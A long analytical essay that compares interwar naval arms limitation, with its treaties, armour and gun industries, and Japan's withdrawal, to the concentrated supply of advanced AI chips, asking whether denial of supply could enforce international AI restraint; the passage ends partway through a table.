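# Why interwar naval powers could not deny each other armaments, and what concentrated chip supply means for AI restraint

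## What is denial leverage, and what did the interwar naval treaties limit?

Between 1922 and 1936 the leading naval powers signed three treaties that limited the size of their warships. The first two also limited the total tonnage of their fleets. The main parties were the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and each could make a battleship's hull, armour plate and heavy guns at home. If one exceeded its limit, the others could protest or build more ships themselves. They could not halt the work by refusing to sell armour or guns, because the offender did not need to buy them.

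The most advanced AI chips come from far fewer suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, lists the narrowest bottlenecks. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Only three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to an AI processor. A country cut off from these suppliers must make do with fewer or weaker chips.

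The governments of the supplying countries, chiefly the United States and its allies, therefore have leverage over AI development that no admiralty had over a rival's battleships. The US government already uses this leverage. In October 2022, it restricted exports of AI chips to China, including chips made outside the United States, as Lamberth and Scharre recount in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. Those controls serve American policy and do not enforce a treaty. It is harder to say whether the same leverage could support an agreement among rivals to limit AI.

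### Five conditions

Denial leverage is the power to stop or slow a rival's programme by withholding something the rival needs and cannot soon replace. It rests on five conditions, which work as a checklist for battleships, chips or anything else:

1. The item is necessary. Without it the rival cannot carry out the programme, or can do so only slowly or at much greater expense.
2. Few can make it. A buyer whom one maker refuses has almost nowhere else to go.
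3. Those few act together. Every government whose refusal counts (the supplier coalition) refuses, and goes on refusing.
4. The target is outside the group. It does not make the item itself.
5. Replacement takes longer than the dispute. The rival cannot build its own source, find a substitute or live off its stocks until the quarrel is over.

All five conditions have to hold at once, at least roughly. The naval powers did not meet the fourth for finished armour and guns. If Britain and the United States had agreed in 1930 to sell Japan no armour plate, Japanese mills would have kept making it. With AI, the same condition favours one side. A coalition led by the United States can refuse chips to China, but it is hard to imagine that coalition refusing them to the United States. A treaty that relied on denial alone would therefore bind China much more tightly than the United States.

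Even when a product has only a few makers, they may not all refuse to sell it. If two of the three memory producers stopped selling to a country and the third carried on, the country would pay more and wait longer, but it would get its memory. EUV machines are single-sourced, meaning that only one firm in the world makes them, so one government's refusal may be enough to block a sale. Making memory and making EUV machines are both chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform and that buyers cannot quickly work around.

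Time is probably the hardest condition to judge. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a supply chain that is slow to expand, and notes that EUV machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Whether that is slow enough depends on how long the dispute lasts. The Washington limits were meant to last until the end of 1936, almost fifteen years after the signing, and any refusal to supply would have had to last as long. No one knows how long restraint on AI would need to last.

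A good can also become less necessary over time. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the computing needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If other kinds of AI follow a similar path, a rival that only wants to match last year's system needs fewer chips each year, while a rival that wants to lead still needs a great many. Denial is more effective against the rival that wants to lead. Lamberth and Scharre argue that it can work even if some chips get through, because a developer at the frontier needs far more chips than a little smuggling can supply.

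### Denial, matching construction and verification

The pressure behind the naval treaties came from matching construction, or answering a rival's excess building by building more oneself. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, quote President Warren Harding telling a friendly journalist a month before the Washington conference opened that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it." Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the Japanese navy, thought Japan was "simply not up to" such a race, and the British Chancellor of the Exchequer, Austen Chamberlain, expected the Americans to outstrip Britain too. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, reports that during the negotiations Japan's naval leaders told Katō they regarded 70 percent of the American tonnage as an absolute minimum. In the same message they accepted less, because a breakdown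 would start a competition that Japan could not win on numbers.

Matching can deter a rival from building but leaves it able to build, so it fails once the rival stops believing in the threat. By the 1930s, Maurer and Maurer write, Japan's naval leaders had decided that American industrial strength would matter little if American politicians lacked the will to use it, and they chose breakout, leaving the agreement to build what it forbade. Denial is less vulnerable to this kind of misjudgement, because a shipyard without armour plate cannot armour a ship, whatever the rival's admirals believe about American politics. But denial also requires suppliers to have the political will to keep turning away a paying customer.

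The distinction matters more for AI than it did for battleships for another reason. An American battleship built in reply to a Japanese one cost money, but it restored the balance. The AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten survey were proposed because their backers fear that the most capable systems could cause a catastrophe. If such a system is dangerous whoever builds it, answering a forbidden one with another adds to the danger. A government that takes this view can still threaten to match a violation, but carrying out the threat would defeat the purpose of the agreement. Denial avoids this problem because it doesn't require building a second dangerous system.

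Verification is the separate task of finding out whether the parties are keeping their word. It can detect a breach, but someone still has to respond. Sastry and colleagues treat "visibility" (knowing who is developing what) and "enforcement" (responding to violations) as separate capacities. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the technical work into stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, stopping new chips from reaching unmonitored places, and finding chips that someone has already hidden. Their analysis ends at detection and leaves open what response should follow. The naval powers had likewise promised to tell one another the keel dates and dimensions of new capital ships, but even with perfect information about a violation, they would still have had to choose between protesting and building ships of their own.

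Denial and verification help each other. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if no new chips leak out, inspectors have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Denial also requires less technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the field, finds that international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist at the standard a government would need, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained. Refusing to ship chips requires none of these tools, although someone still has to catch smugglers.

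Denial cannot take back what a rival already has. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown holders. An embargo would leave all of these chips running, just as a refusal to sell armour in 1922 would have left Japan with the ten capital ships it was keeping.

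### The treaties and their limits

The Washington treaty of 6 February 1922 dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. It defined a new capital ship as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, 1922). It limited the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each (His Majesty's Stationery Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924). No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. With a few listed exceptions, none of the five powers could start a new one for ten years. By Maurer and Maurer's count, Britain,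 Japan and the United States agreed to scrap or cancel a total of 66 capital ships.

Some accounts give rounder numbers. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a short history published by the US Navy, and Costlow both put the American and British shares at 500,000 tons each and the Japanese share at 300,000. These numbers probably reflect the 500,650 and 301,320 tons of existing ships that the United States and Japan at first kept. The higher figures were the treaty's ceilings for replacement tonnage.

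The Washington treaty capped the size of a cruiser at 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, and naval competition shifted to cruisers. The London treaty of 22 April 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, added overall limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies. Those limits did not apply to France and Italy. The treaty also extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936, except for some replacements that France and Italy were already entitled to build.

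| Total tonnage allowed | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers (1930) | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 | no total | no total |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | no total | no total |
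| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | no total | no total |

The limits on total tonnage ended when the earlier treaties expired on 31 December 1936. Japan had given notice in 1934 that it would not renew. At the London conference that followed, it asked for a common upper limit in place of the ratios, and it walked out after a few weeks. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), the chief American delegate told the Senate that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the old limits and ratios. The treaty that the United States, Britain and France signed on 25 March 1936 kept the 35,000-ton limit on each capital ship. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows that it also lowered the maximum gun size to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 if any of the Washington powers failed to agree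 by April 1937. The signatories had to announce their building plans in advance, but the treaty did not limit how many ships they could build.

These limits all applied to finished ships. A power could make as much armour plate and train as many gunmakers as it liked, as long as its fleet stayed within its tonnage limit. Lamberth and Scharre notice the same pattern across the arms agreements of 1868 to 1936. Governments restricted particular weapons, or how armies and navies could use them, but never tried to stop the spread of the underlying science and technology.

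### Why proposed AI limits fall on compute

Most proposals for AI restraint, meaning an agreed limit on how far or how fast the most capable systems develop, instead start by limiting an input, compute, which is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to control than the other inputs. Anyone can easily copy data or an algorithm once it is public, and skilled people are hard to measure and have civil liberties. Compute comes from physical chips, and training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised ones in large buildings that draw a great deal of power, so outsiders have some chance of seeing it. Whoever holds a chip can also keep others from using it, and, in the paper's words, "chips can be counted." An agreement can therefore set a numerical limit. Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement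 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set such a ceiling, but the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

A recent proposal departs from this habit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported in November that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wanted developers to adopt common limits with perplexity as a shared metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. This is closer to the naval approach because it limits the finished product, but it also requires agreement on a unit, just as the treaty negotiators of 1922 had to agree that a ship's tonnage excluded its fuel.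 Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look nearer to any fixed limit. Even with a fair unit, no supplier can withhold a perplexity score, so a government that wanted to hold an unwilling developer to the limit by denial would still have to restrict that developer's access to chips.

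## Who made the armour, heavy guns and hulls?

The hull was the easiest part of a capital ship to obtain. Merchant shipbuilding gave the yards work between naval orders, and the same slipways, cranes and riveters could be used for merchant ships and warships. Armour and heavy guns had almost no civilian use, so a government that wanted to make its own had to support an industry with very few other customers. All five Washington powers did this.

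### Making a plate and a gun

The thickest protection on most battleships was face-hardened armour, which is steel plate with a very hard front, to break up the shell, and a tough back, to keep the plate from shattering. DeRocher and Meyer (1947), in *Ballistic Tests and Metallurgical Examination of Japanese Heavy Armor Plate*, compare how American and Japanese works made it. The order of work was much the same everywhere:

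1. Steelmakers melted steel with nickel and chromium in an open-hearth furnace. The Japanese plates had nearly 4 percent nickel and about 2 percent chromium.
2. They cast the steel as one large ingot. A plate 15 feet long, 10 feet wide and 12 inches thick weighs about 33 tons, and the ingot had to be a good deal heavier, because its ends went for scrap.
3. They squeezed the ingot down to the right thickness. American makers forged almost every plate above 4 inches under a press. The Japanese forged first and then rolled.
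4. Most makers then baked extra carbon into the face, a process called cementing, which kept a furnace busy for days or weeks. The Japanese left this step out for the plates of their last battleships.
5. They bent and trimmed the plate to fit the ship while ordinary tools could still cut it.
6. They heated the face much hotter than the back and cooled it suddenly, with a water spray in the United States and in oil in Japan.

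Armour makers could not avoid needing big presses and furnaces by using smaller plates. StudyLight's *armour plate*, an old encyclopaedia article, explains that a shell hitting near a plate's edge tends to break a piece off, so designers wanted as few joints as possible. A small plate might also stop a shell but be driven into the ship itself.

A heavy gun needed similar furnaces and presses, plus very long lathes. Japan's 41-centimetre gun, which entered service in 1921, weighed 100 tons and was 18.8 metres long, according to NavWeaps. Workers forged several steel tubes for such a gun, bored them out, and hardened them in furnaces and oil baths deep enough to hold a tube upright. They bored the inner tube again to its exact size. Then they heated an outer tube until it expanded, lowered it over the inner one and let it shrink tight. The squeeze helped the inner tube withstand the firing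 gas, which in the Japanese gun pressed outward at about 19 tons per square inch. British makers got some of the same effect by winding the tube with miles of steel wire under tension. Finally, workers cut the rifling, which in the Japanese gun was 84 spiral grooves, and fitted the breech. The finished gun still needed a mounting to aim and load it, and the turret for two of the Japanese guns weighed about 1,000 tons.

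Little of this plant had any other profitable use. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930*, a history based on company records, quotes Lionel Hichens, the chairman of Cammell Laird, who told shareholders in 1920 that the armour department's costly equipment was "useless for any other purpose" and would have to be scrapped if the company gave up armour. A director of John Brown, another Sheffield steelmaker, wrote in 1922 that the men had taken years to train. Both had an interest in saying so, since they wanted government money, but naval officials said much the same in private. The same history quotes the navy's chief ship designer, Eustace Tennyson d'Eyncourt, who warned in 1919 that Britain would fall behind unless it provided for the skilled workers who made armour.

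### The plants, country by country

The table lists the main works of the 1920s and 1930s but leaves out some smaller makers. Yards and steelworks changed owners and names, so it is a guide to where the capacity was.

| | Heavy armour | Heavy guns | Capital-ship hulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Vickers, Armstrong, Cammell Laird, John Brown, Beardmore; from 1930 English Steel, Firth-Brown, Beardmore | Vickers and Armstrong (merged in 1927), Beardmore, the state's Woolwich Arsenal | Armstrong on the Tyne, Cammell Laird at Birkenhead, John Brown at Clydebank, Fairfield at Glasgow, the Royal Dockyards |
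| United States | Bethlehem, Carnegie (later Carnegie-Illinois), Midvale | Naval Gun Factory, Washington | Navy yards at New York and Philadelphia; Newport News; New York Shipbuilding; Bethlehem at Quincy |
| Japan | Kure Naval Arsenal | Kure Naval Arsenal, Muroran Ironworks | Navy yards at Kure and Yokosuka; Mitsubishi at Nagasaki; Kawasaki at Kobe |
| France | Schneider at Le Creusot, the Saint-Chamond works | The navy's foundry at Ruelle, Schneider | Brest navy yard, private yards at Saint-Nazaire |
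| Italy | Terni | Ansaldo at Genoa, Odero-Terni-Orlando at La Spezia | Ansaldo at Genoa, Cantieri Riuniti dell'Adriatico at Trieste |

Britain started with the largest industry, but according to *Factories and Plant*, a volume of the British official history of the Second World War, only Armstrong, Vickers and Beardmore could both build and equip a warship before 1914. John Brown and Cammell Laird had steelworks and shipyards but could not finish a heavy gun, so they joined with Fairfield to set up the Coventry Ordnance Works. The state arsenal at Woolwich took about half of the navy's gun orders between 1900 and 1914. But the state had no armour plant, so the Royal Dockyards could build a battleship's hull but had to buy its armour plate.

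The United States similarly divided the work between the state and private industry. Private companies made the armour, and the navy finished its largest guns in its own factory. Japan relied much more on the state. Kure Naval Arsenal made armour, guns and turrets and built ships on the same site. According to NavWeaps, Kure and Muroran together made about forty 41-centimetre guns, which were the first heavy guns designed entirely by the Japanese. Japan had earlier relied on British yards. It bought the battlecruiser *Kongō* from Vickers and then made Vickers armour at home under licence, according to NavWeaps.

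France and Italy built no new capital ships in the 1920s, so their plants are easier to judge by the ships they began in the 1930s. France started *Dunkerque* at Brest in 1932 and the larger *Richelieu* there in 1935, and Italy started two 15-inch-gun battleships at Genoa and Trieste in 1934. Each country made most of the guns and armour for these ships in its own works.

On this count, only about a dozen works in the five countries made heavy armour in the mid-1920s, and in Japan and Italy a single works made most of it. But each country had at least one. Losing the works at Kure would have crippled Japanese battleship building, but a foreign government could have shut it only by bombing it.

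### Paying for idle plant

The Washington treaty left British armour makers with very little to do. In October 1921 John Brown won an order for 9,700 tons of armour, part of the plate for four new battlecruisers, and expected it to fill the armour shops for two years. The Admiralty suspended the work the next month and later cancelled it. Hichens told Cammell Laird's shareholders in 1929 that before the war the company had thought its armour shops empty if they handled less than about 6,000 tons a year, and that they now had perhaps 200. In 1930 John Brown's chairman, Lord Aberconway, complained that the Admiralty had ordered less than 50 tons in all of 1929.

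The government decided to keep the plants anyway. On 9 November 1926, the Labour MP Charles Ammon told the First Lord of the Admiralty, William Bridgeman, that Britain had five armour plants and that one of them could make all the plate for the cruisers the treaty allowed until 1931 (Hansard 1926). He asked whether the Admiralty was persuading the makers to keep their plant and technical staff until heavy shipbuilding resumed. Bridgeman did not dispute the figures and said the necessary steps were complete. Eight days later, he explained that these steps gave each maker a share of the orders, at prices that allowed for the higher cost of making small quantities (Hansard 1926).

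The arrangement had begun the year before. The makers promised to keep enough plant and skilled staff to produce a minimum tonnage each year, and the Admiralty promised to buy armour only from them as long as their price, quality and delivery were satisfactory. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* gives the subsidies for 1925 as £86,000 each for Vickers and Armstrong, £49,078 for John Brown and £41,365 for Cammell Laird. These may have been separate payments or the extra that Bridgeman described as part of the price. They totalled about £262,000, little more than the £250,000 that Cammell Laird had planned in 1921 to spend on modernising its armour department. The Admiralty had made a similar bargain over armour-piercing shells in 1922. Hadfields took five-eighths of the orders and Firth three-eighths, and both had to keep a minimum number of skilled workers.

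Jobs were one reason to pay for plant that nobody needed, since about 40,000 men were out of work in Sheffield when the 1921 orders came. The experience of earlier wars mattered more. *Factories and Plant* describes how peacetime orders were too small to support the plant required for the Crimean War, the South African War and the First World War. In 1914 naval work already filled the specialised factories. The army got more than 90 percent of its wartime guns from private industry, and it sometimes had to drop plans for new guns because the navy needed the plant. Some shortages were easy to fix. Ordinary engineering works could learn to machine light shells, and the United States supplied well over a million rifles. But heavy shells needed an experienced manufacturer, and armour and big guns probably needed one even more because they required special presses and furnaces.

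The war had also shown how easily a country could lose access to foreign suppliers. The Allied blockade had stopped much of Germany's overseas trade, and German submarines had come close to doing the same to Britain. British planners still worried about this in 1936, when they decided to stockpile raw materials in case war disrupted European supplies or American neutrality policy stopped shipments. A navy with these fears would not willingly have depended on a foreign armour works.

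The subsidies preserved skills and some machinery, but little output. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter from another volume of the official history, reports that five firms could make 60,000 tons of armour a year at the end of 1918. The treaty left three firms with a capacity of about 3,500 tons, a fall of 94 percent. The number of makers fell in stages. Parliament heard of five plants in 1926, and the main mergers ran from 1927 to 1930. By then, according to the Business History Conference, the remaining makers were English Steel, Firth-Brown and Beardmore.

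Rebuilding Britain's capacity to make armour took most of the 1930s. After 1931 the Admiralty helped to pay for plant that could make another 18,000 tons a year, but some of it was still not ready at the end of 1937. The Admiralty paid for further extensions in 1936 and 1938, and bought some armour plate from Czechoslovakia to make up the shortfall. By mid-1938 Britain had enough plant to work up to about 62,000 tons a year in wartime, slightly more than in 1918.

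Britain thus needed about seven years to restore its capacity, even though it began with working firms, trained crews and proven methods. A country without these would have needed longer. If a naval power had bought its armour abroad, a refusal to sell might well have delayed its battleships for most of a treaty's term. The naval powers avoided that risk by paying for plants they hardly used.

Gun mountings were a worse bottleneck than armour when Britain rearmed. The Admiralty had agreed with Vickers in 1923 to preserve the capacity to make them, but by early 1938 deliveries were at least three months late, mainly because of a shortage of skilled workers. Fire-control gear, the instruments that aimed the guns, was also late. The Admiralty had to reschedule its whole building programme around the mountings. This meant it needed armour and heavy guns later, which eased those shortages. It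 is therefore hard to say how well the armour subsidy would have worked if everything else had arrived on time.

Shipbuilding capacity had also shrunk. According to the book version of *Planning and Profits*, Harold Brown, the War Office's head of munitions production, wanted to use Beardmore's empty yard at Dalmuir in 1937. But its owners had stripped out the equipment before 1933, and the wait for new machine tools was too long.

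Buying only from British firms also gave those firms considerable power over prices. *Planning and Profits* (Miller 2015), the thesis behind the book, shows that warship builders outside the government's circle of advisers formed a price-fixing ring in the lean 1920s. By the 1930s the ring was one of Britain's most sophisticated profiteering groups, and the Admiralty did not shut it down until 1941.

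### How good was Japan's home-made armour?

After the war, the US Navy's technical mission collected armour plates from Kure Naval Arsenal and a Japanese naval proving ground, and sent eighteen of them to the proving ground at Dahlgren, Virginia. In September and October 1946, gunners there fired at twelve of the plates, which ranged from 3 to 26 inches thick.

DeRocher and Meyer describe the method. The crew fixed each plate about 400 feet from the gun, at a chosen angle, with sand behind it to catch the shell. They magnetised the shell and fired it through coils of wire, which recorded its speed. From the shots that went through and the shots that did not, they estimated the plate's ballistic limit, the lowest speed at which that shell would go completely through. They then expressed the limit as a percentage of the speed predicted by a standard formula:

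V = F × √e × d ÷ (41.57 × √m × cos θ)

F = 6 × (e/d − 0.45) × (θ² + 2,000) + 40,000

V is the speed in feet per second, e the plate's thickness and d the shell's diameter in inches, m the shell's weight in pounds, and θ the angle in degrees away from a square hit. For the 26-inch plate and a 16-inch shell of 2,700 pounds hitting it squarely, V is about 2,043 feet per second. The testers put the plate's limit at 90 percent of that, or 1,839. Average American plate also scored below 100 in some conditions, so a score below 100 was not in itself a failure, and the meaningful measure is the gap between Japanese and American plate under the same conditions.

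| Thickness (inches) | Type | Japanese plate (%) | Average US plate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.25 | face-hardened | 118 | 112.8 |
| 13 | face-hardened | 87 | 89.7 |
| 15 | face-hardened | 82 | 89.6 |
| 26 | face-hardened | 90 | none made |
| 3 | uniform | 107 | 110.6 |
| 3.25 (two plates) | uniform | 101–102 and 104–105 | 111.8 |
| 6 (two plates) | uniform | 98 and 98 | 107.2 |
| 7 | uniform | 94 | 105.4 |
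| 9.75 | uniform | 94–95 | 96.3 |
| 12 | uniform | 91 | 95.1 (13.5-inch plate) |

Ten of the twelve plates were worse than average American armour. The 7.25-inch plate was as good as the best American plate of its thickness. The table shows its result against one type of 8-inch shell; against another type, with a harder cap, it scored 110 to 111, compared with an American average of 109.7. The last plate was 26 inches thick. The United States had never made a plate of that thickness to compare it with, but DeRocher and Meyer thought it inferior too.

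These gaps were real but not disabling. By the same formula, the 15-inch Japanese plate protected a ship about as well as an average American plate 13.5 inches thick, so a designer could make up the difference with another inch and a half of steel. Under a 35,000-ton limit, the designer had to offset that extra weight by cutting something else on board, so poor armour handicapped a navy most while it was keeping to the treaty.

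The Japanese steel contained long streaks of impurities and broke easily under a sudden blow. The makers of the face-hardened plates aimed to harden about 30 to 33 percent of the thickness but managed somewhat less. *Japanese Research and Development* (1948), a British naval journal's extracts from the American mission's report, states that Japanese heavy armour averaged less than 0.02 percent sulphur, an impurity that weakens steel. But Dahlgren's chemists found more than 0.02 percent in eleven of the twelve plates.

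Some of the trouble may have come from wartime shortages. Japan was short of nickel, and several of the test plates were types its metallurgists had developed to save nickel and chromium by using copper or molybdenum. According to the same extracts, pre-war Japanese steel was purer. The twelve plates also came from an arsenal and a test range, so they may not fully represent the armour fitted to ships.

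NavWeaps goes further and argues that Japan could have matched anyone's armour if its navy had asked for it. It says the Japanese were content to equal the best British plate of the First World War and did not try to improve on it, whereas the Americans did in the 1930s. The main evidence is the excellent 7.25-inch plate, which may have drawn on German data. But that is one fairly thin experimental plate, and DeRocher and Meyer could not explain why it did so well when its steel was no cleaner than the rest. Another NavWeaps page also says that the Japanese navy used imported German plates for a bomb test in January 1941 because Japanese industry could not make deck armour close to the American standard, which contradicts the claim that Japan could have matched anyone.

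The 26-inch plate came from a turret for *Shinano*, which the navy began as a sister of the battleship *Yamato* but finished as an aircraft carrier. The plate was brittle inside because Kure had cooled it too slowly, and both shots snapped it in two. Hits like those could have put the turret out of action. On the ship, however, the plate would have leaned back at about 45 degrees. DeRocher and Meyer calculated that at that slope no modern American 16-inch shell could have gone through it at any range.

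## How were the naval treaties enforced without control over supply?

None of the three naval treaties set a penalty for violations, created an inspectorate or a court, or committed members to stop trading with one that cheated. The main restraint on a navy was that the others would probably learn of any large excess and could respond. The treaties came closest to controlling supply in a few articles on ships that one country built for another.

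### Ships for foreign navies

Countries without big yards bought their battleships abroad, which left a gap in the limits. A British yard might build a 45,000-ton battleship for a South American customer, and in a crisis the Royal Navy might take it over. A power with ships to scrap might instead sell them to a friend. Four articles of the Washington treaty, in the His Majesty's Stationery Office text, closed this gap:

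- Article XV applied the treaty's limits on size and guns to any warship that a member built for an outsider.
- Article XVI obliged that member to tell the others when it signed the contract and laid the keel, and to give the ship's displacement and dimensions.
- Article XVII forbade a member at war to use a warship that it was building for another country, or had built but not delivered.
- Article XVIII forbade members to give, sell or otherwise transfer a warship to any foreign navy.

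The negotiators evidently took the problem seriously, since a member at war could suspend most of the treaty but not Article XVII. The 1936 treaty (NavWeaps text) kept the ban on transfers and the duty to report ships built for non-members.

These rules did restrict supply to countries that could not build their own warships, since none of the five powers could lawfully sell them an oversized battleship. But they gave no member a way to cut off another's supplies. They covered complete warships but not armour plate, guns, turrets or machine tools, so Vickers could have sold Japan a set of gun forgings without breaking any of them. They also applied to everyone at all times, and no article required members to stop supplying a power that exceeded its limits. Article XVIII kept Japan from buying a used British battleship, but Japan did not need one because it could build its own at Kure and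 Yokosuka.

### Information, notice and escalation

The treaties relied instead on each navy knowing what the others were building. The Washington treaty required reports on new capital ships and aircraft carriers. The 1930 treaty (also reproduced by NavWeaps) extended this requirement to most smaller warships, with one report due within a month of laying the keel and another within a month of completion. The 1936 treaty required reports before construction began. Each signatory had to send the others its building programme every year, followed by fifteen details of each ship, including its designed speed and number of guns. It then had to wait four months before laying the keel, which gave a rival time to object or plan a reply.

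The government building each ship supplied all these figures. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, a thesis based on British and American archives, considers warships much easier to regulate than aircraft or army weapons because they are hard to hide or build quickly. But outsiders could not weigh a ship to check its declared tonnage. Japan declared the heavy cruisers of its *Nachi* and *Atago* classes at 10,000 tons each, though they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more.

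*Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, argues that the limits were still worth having because it was better to face a "10,000-ton" cruiser that really displaced 12,000 tons than a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns. That seems right, since a navy could build a ship a fifth or a third over the limit and misreport its displacement, but it could hardly do the same with a ship twice the limit.

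The rules for leaving also discouraged a sudden breakout. Under Article XXIII, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the Washington treaty would run until at least the end of 1936, and a member had to give two years' notice to end it. One member's notice ended the treaty for all five, so a power could not leave and build freely while its rivals stayed bound.

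Escalator clauses dealt with outsiders that built too much. Article 21 of the 1930 treaty let Britain, the United States or Japan exceed its limits on cruisers, destroyers or submarines if new building by another power endangered its security. A country that did so had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then add in proportion. Britain needed the clause most, because France and Italy had not accepted those limits. According to Hall, Britain held back from using it for fear of upsetting the balance among the three. Japan invoked the clause for submarines in 1936, the treaty's last year, and the U.S. State Department did not question Japan's right to be "the sole judge" of its own needs.

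Article 25 of the 1936 treaty applied the same idea to the size of ships and guns. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits, any signatory could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. It first had to notify the others and allow three months for talks. The treaty's remedy for an oversized ship was therefore to let the signatories build matching ones.

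### How the limits ended, 1934 to 1938

By the end of 1933 Japan was only 600 tons below its construction limit under the London treaty, while the United States was 157,280 tons below its own. Hall judges that Japan had reached effective parity with the US Navy by building what the treaty allowed. In March 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt signed an act authorising 102 ships and 1,184 aircraft by 1942, but Congress still had to vote the money.

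Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. In a covering note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Hiroshi Saito wrote that Japan had wanted all the powers to give notice together, but none had agreed, so it was acting alone under Article XXIII. He added that Japan had no intention of "naval aggrandisement".

The American government could not call this a breach. Secretary of State Cordell Hull acknowledged the same day that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty (*Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, 1934). A State Department telegram from the same period warned against blaming Japan for something "she has a legal right to do".

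The limits stayed in force for two more years, and the Japanese prepared for their end. Hall notes that Japan's building programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships that the navy planned to complete in 1937. When the Japanese delegates left the London conference on 15 January 1936, the *Los Angeles Times* announced, "So now for a naval race!" The historian Roger Dingman quotes the headline in a 2010 article for the U.S. Naval Institute and writes that American and British leaders were not alarmed because they were sure they would win.

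The limits on total tonnage lapsed on 31 December 1936, and the 14-inch limit on guns lapsed soon after. Britain tried to isolate Japan over the gun limit. According to a U.S. State Department telegram, the British ambassador was to tell Tokyo that the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union had all accepted the limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and to ask whether Japan wanted to be the only power against it.

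Japan declined the limit on 27 March 1937, as Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told the House of Commons (Hansard 1937). The maximum gun calibre therefore went back to 16 inches. In July the United States announced "with the greatest reluctance" that its two new battleships would carry 16-inch guns, according to the newspaper report *Mounting Big Guns* (Papers Past).

By then the US Navy was hearing rumours of larger Japanese ships. A Washington newspaper story of March 1937, reprinted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *United States* (1937), mentioned one or two of 45,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The Americans wanted to respond, but Article 25 allowed this only if a ship that broke the limits existed or had been authorised. In a telegram of 8 March 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of such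 a ship.

He got around this by treating Japan's secrecy as evidence. Later that month, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he drafted a justification for using the article, arguing that the signatories had to accept the reports because Japan refused to disclose what it was building. The Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938) reported that Japan did not intend to reply to the American and British notes.

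On 30 June 1938 the United States, Britain and France raised the limit on a capital ship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, had wanted no tonnage limit. Duff Cooper, First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Commons that Britain had wanted a lower limit and would keep its own ships to 40,000 tons for the time being (Hansard 1938).

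The rumours about the guns were correct, but the ship was larger than rumoured. Japan had begun building *Yamato* at Kure in November 1937, and it displaced more than 60,000 tons. The other powers took three and a half years after Japan's notice to agree on a new limit. That limit was still well below *Yamato*'s displacement, and none of their steps made the ship harder to build.

### If Britain and the United States had refused to sell in 1935

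If in January 1935 the British and American governments had answered Japan's notice of withdrawal by jointly refusing to sell it armour, heavy guns or hulls, the refusal would probably have given them little leverage, judging by the five conditions for denial leverage.

| Condition | Japan in 1935 |
|---|---|
| The item is necessary | Held. Japan could not build a battleship without armour, guns and a hull. |
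| Few can make it | Held in part. Only about a dozen works in the five treaty powers made heavy armour, but Germany and Czechoslovakia made it too. |
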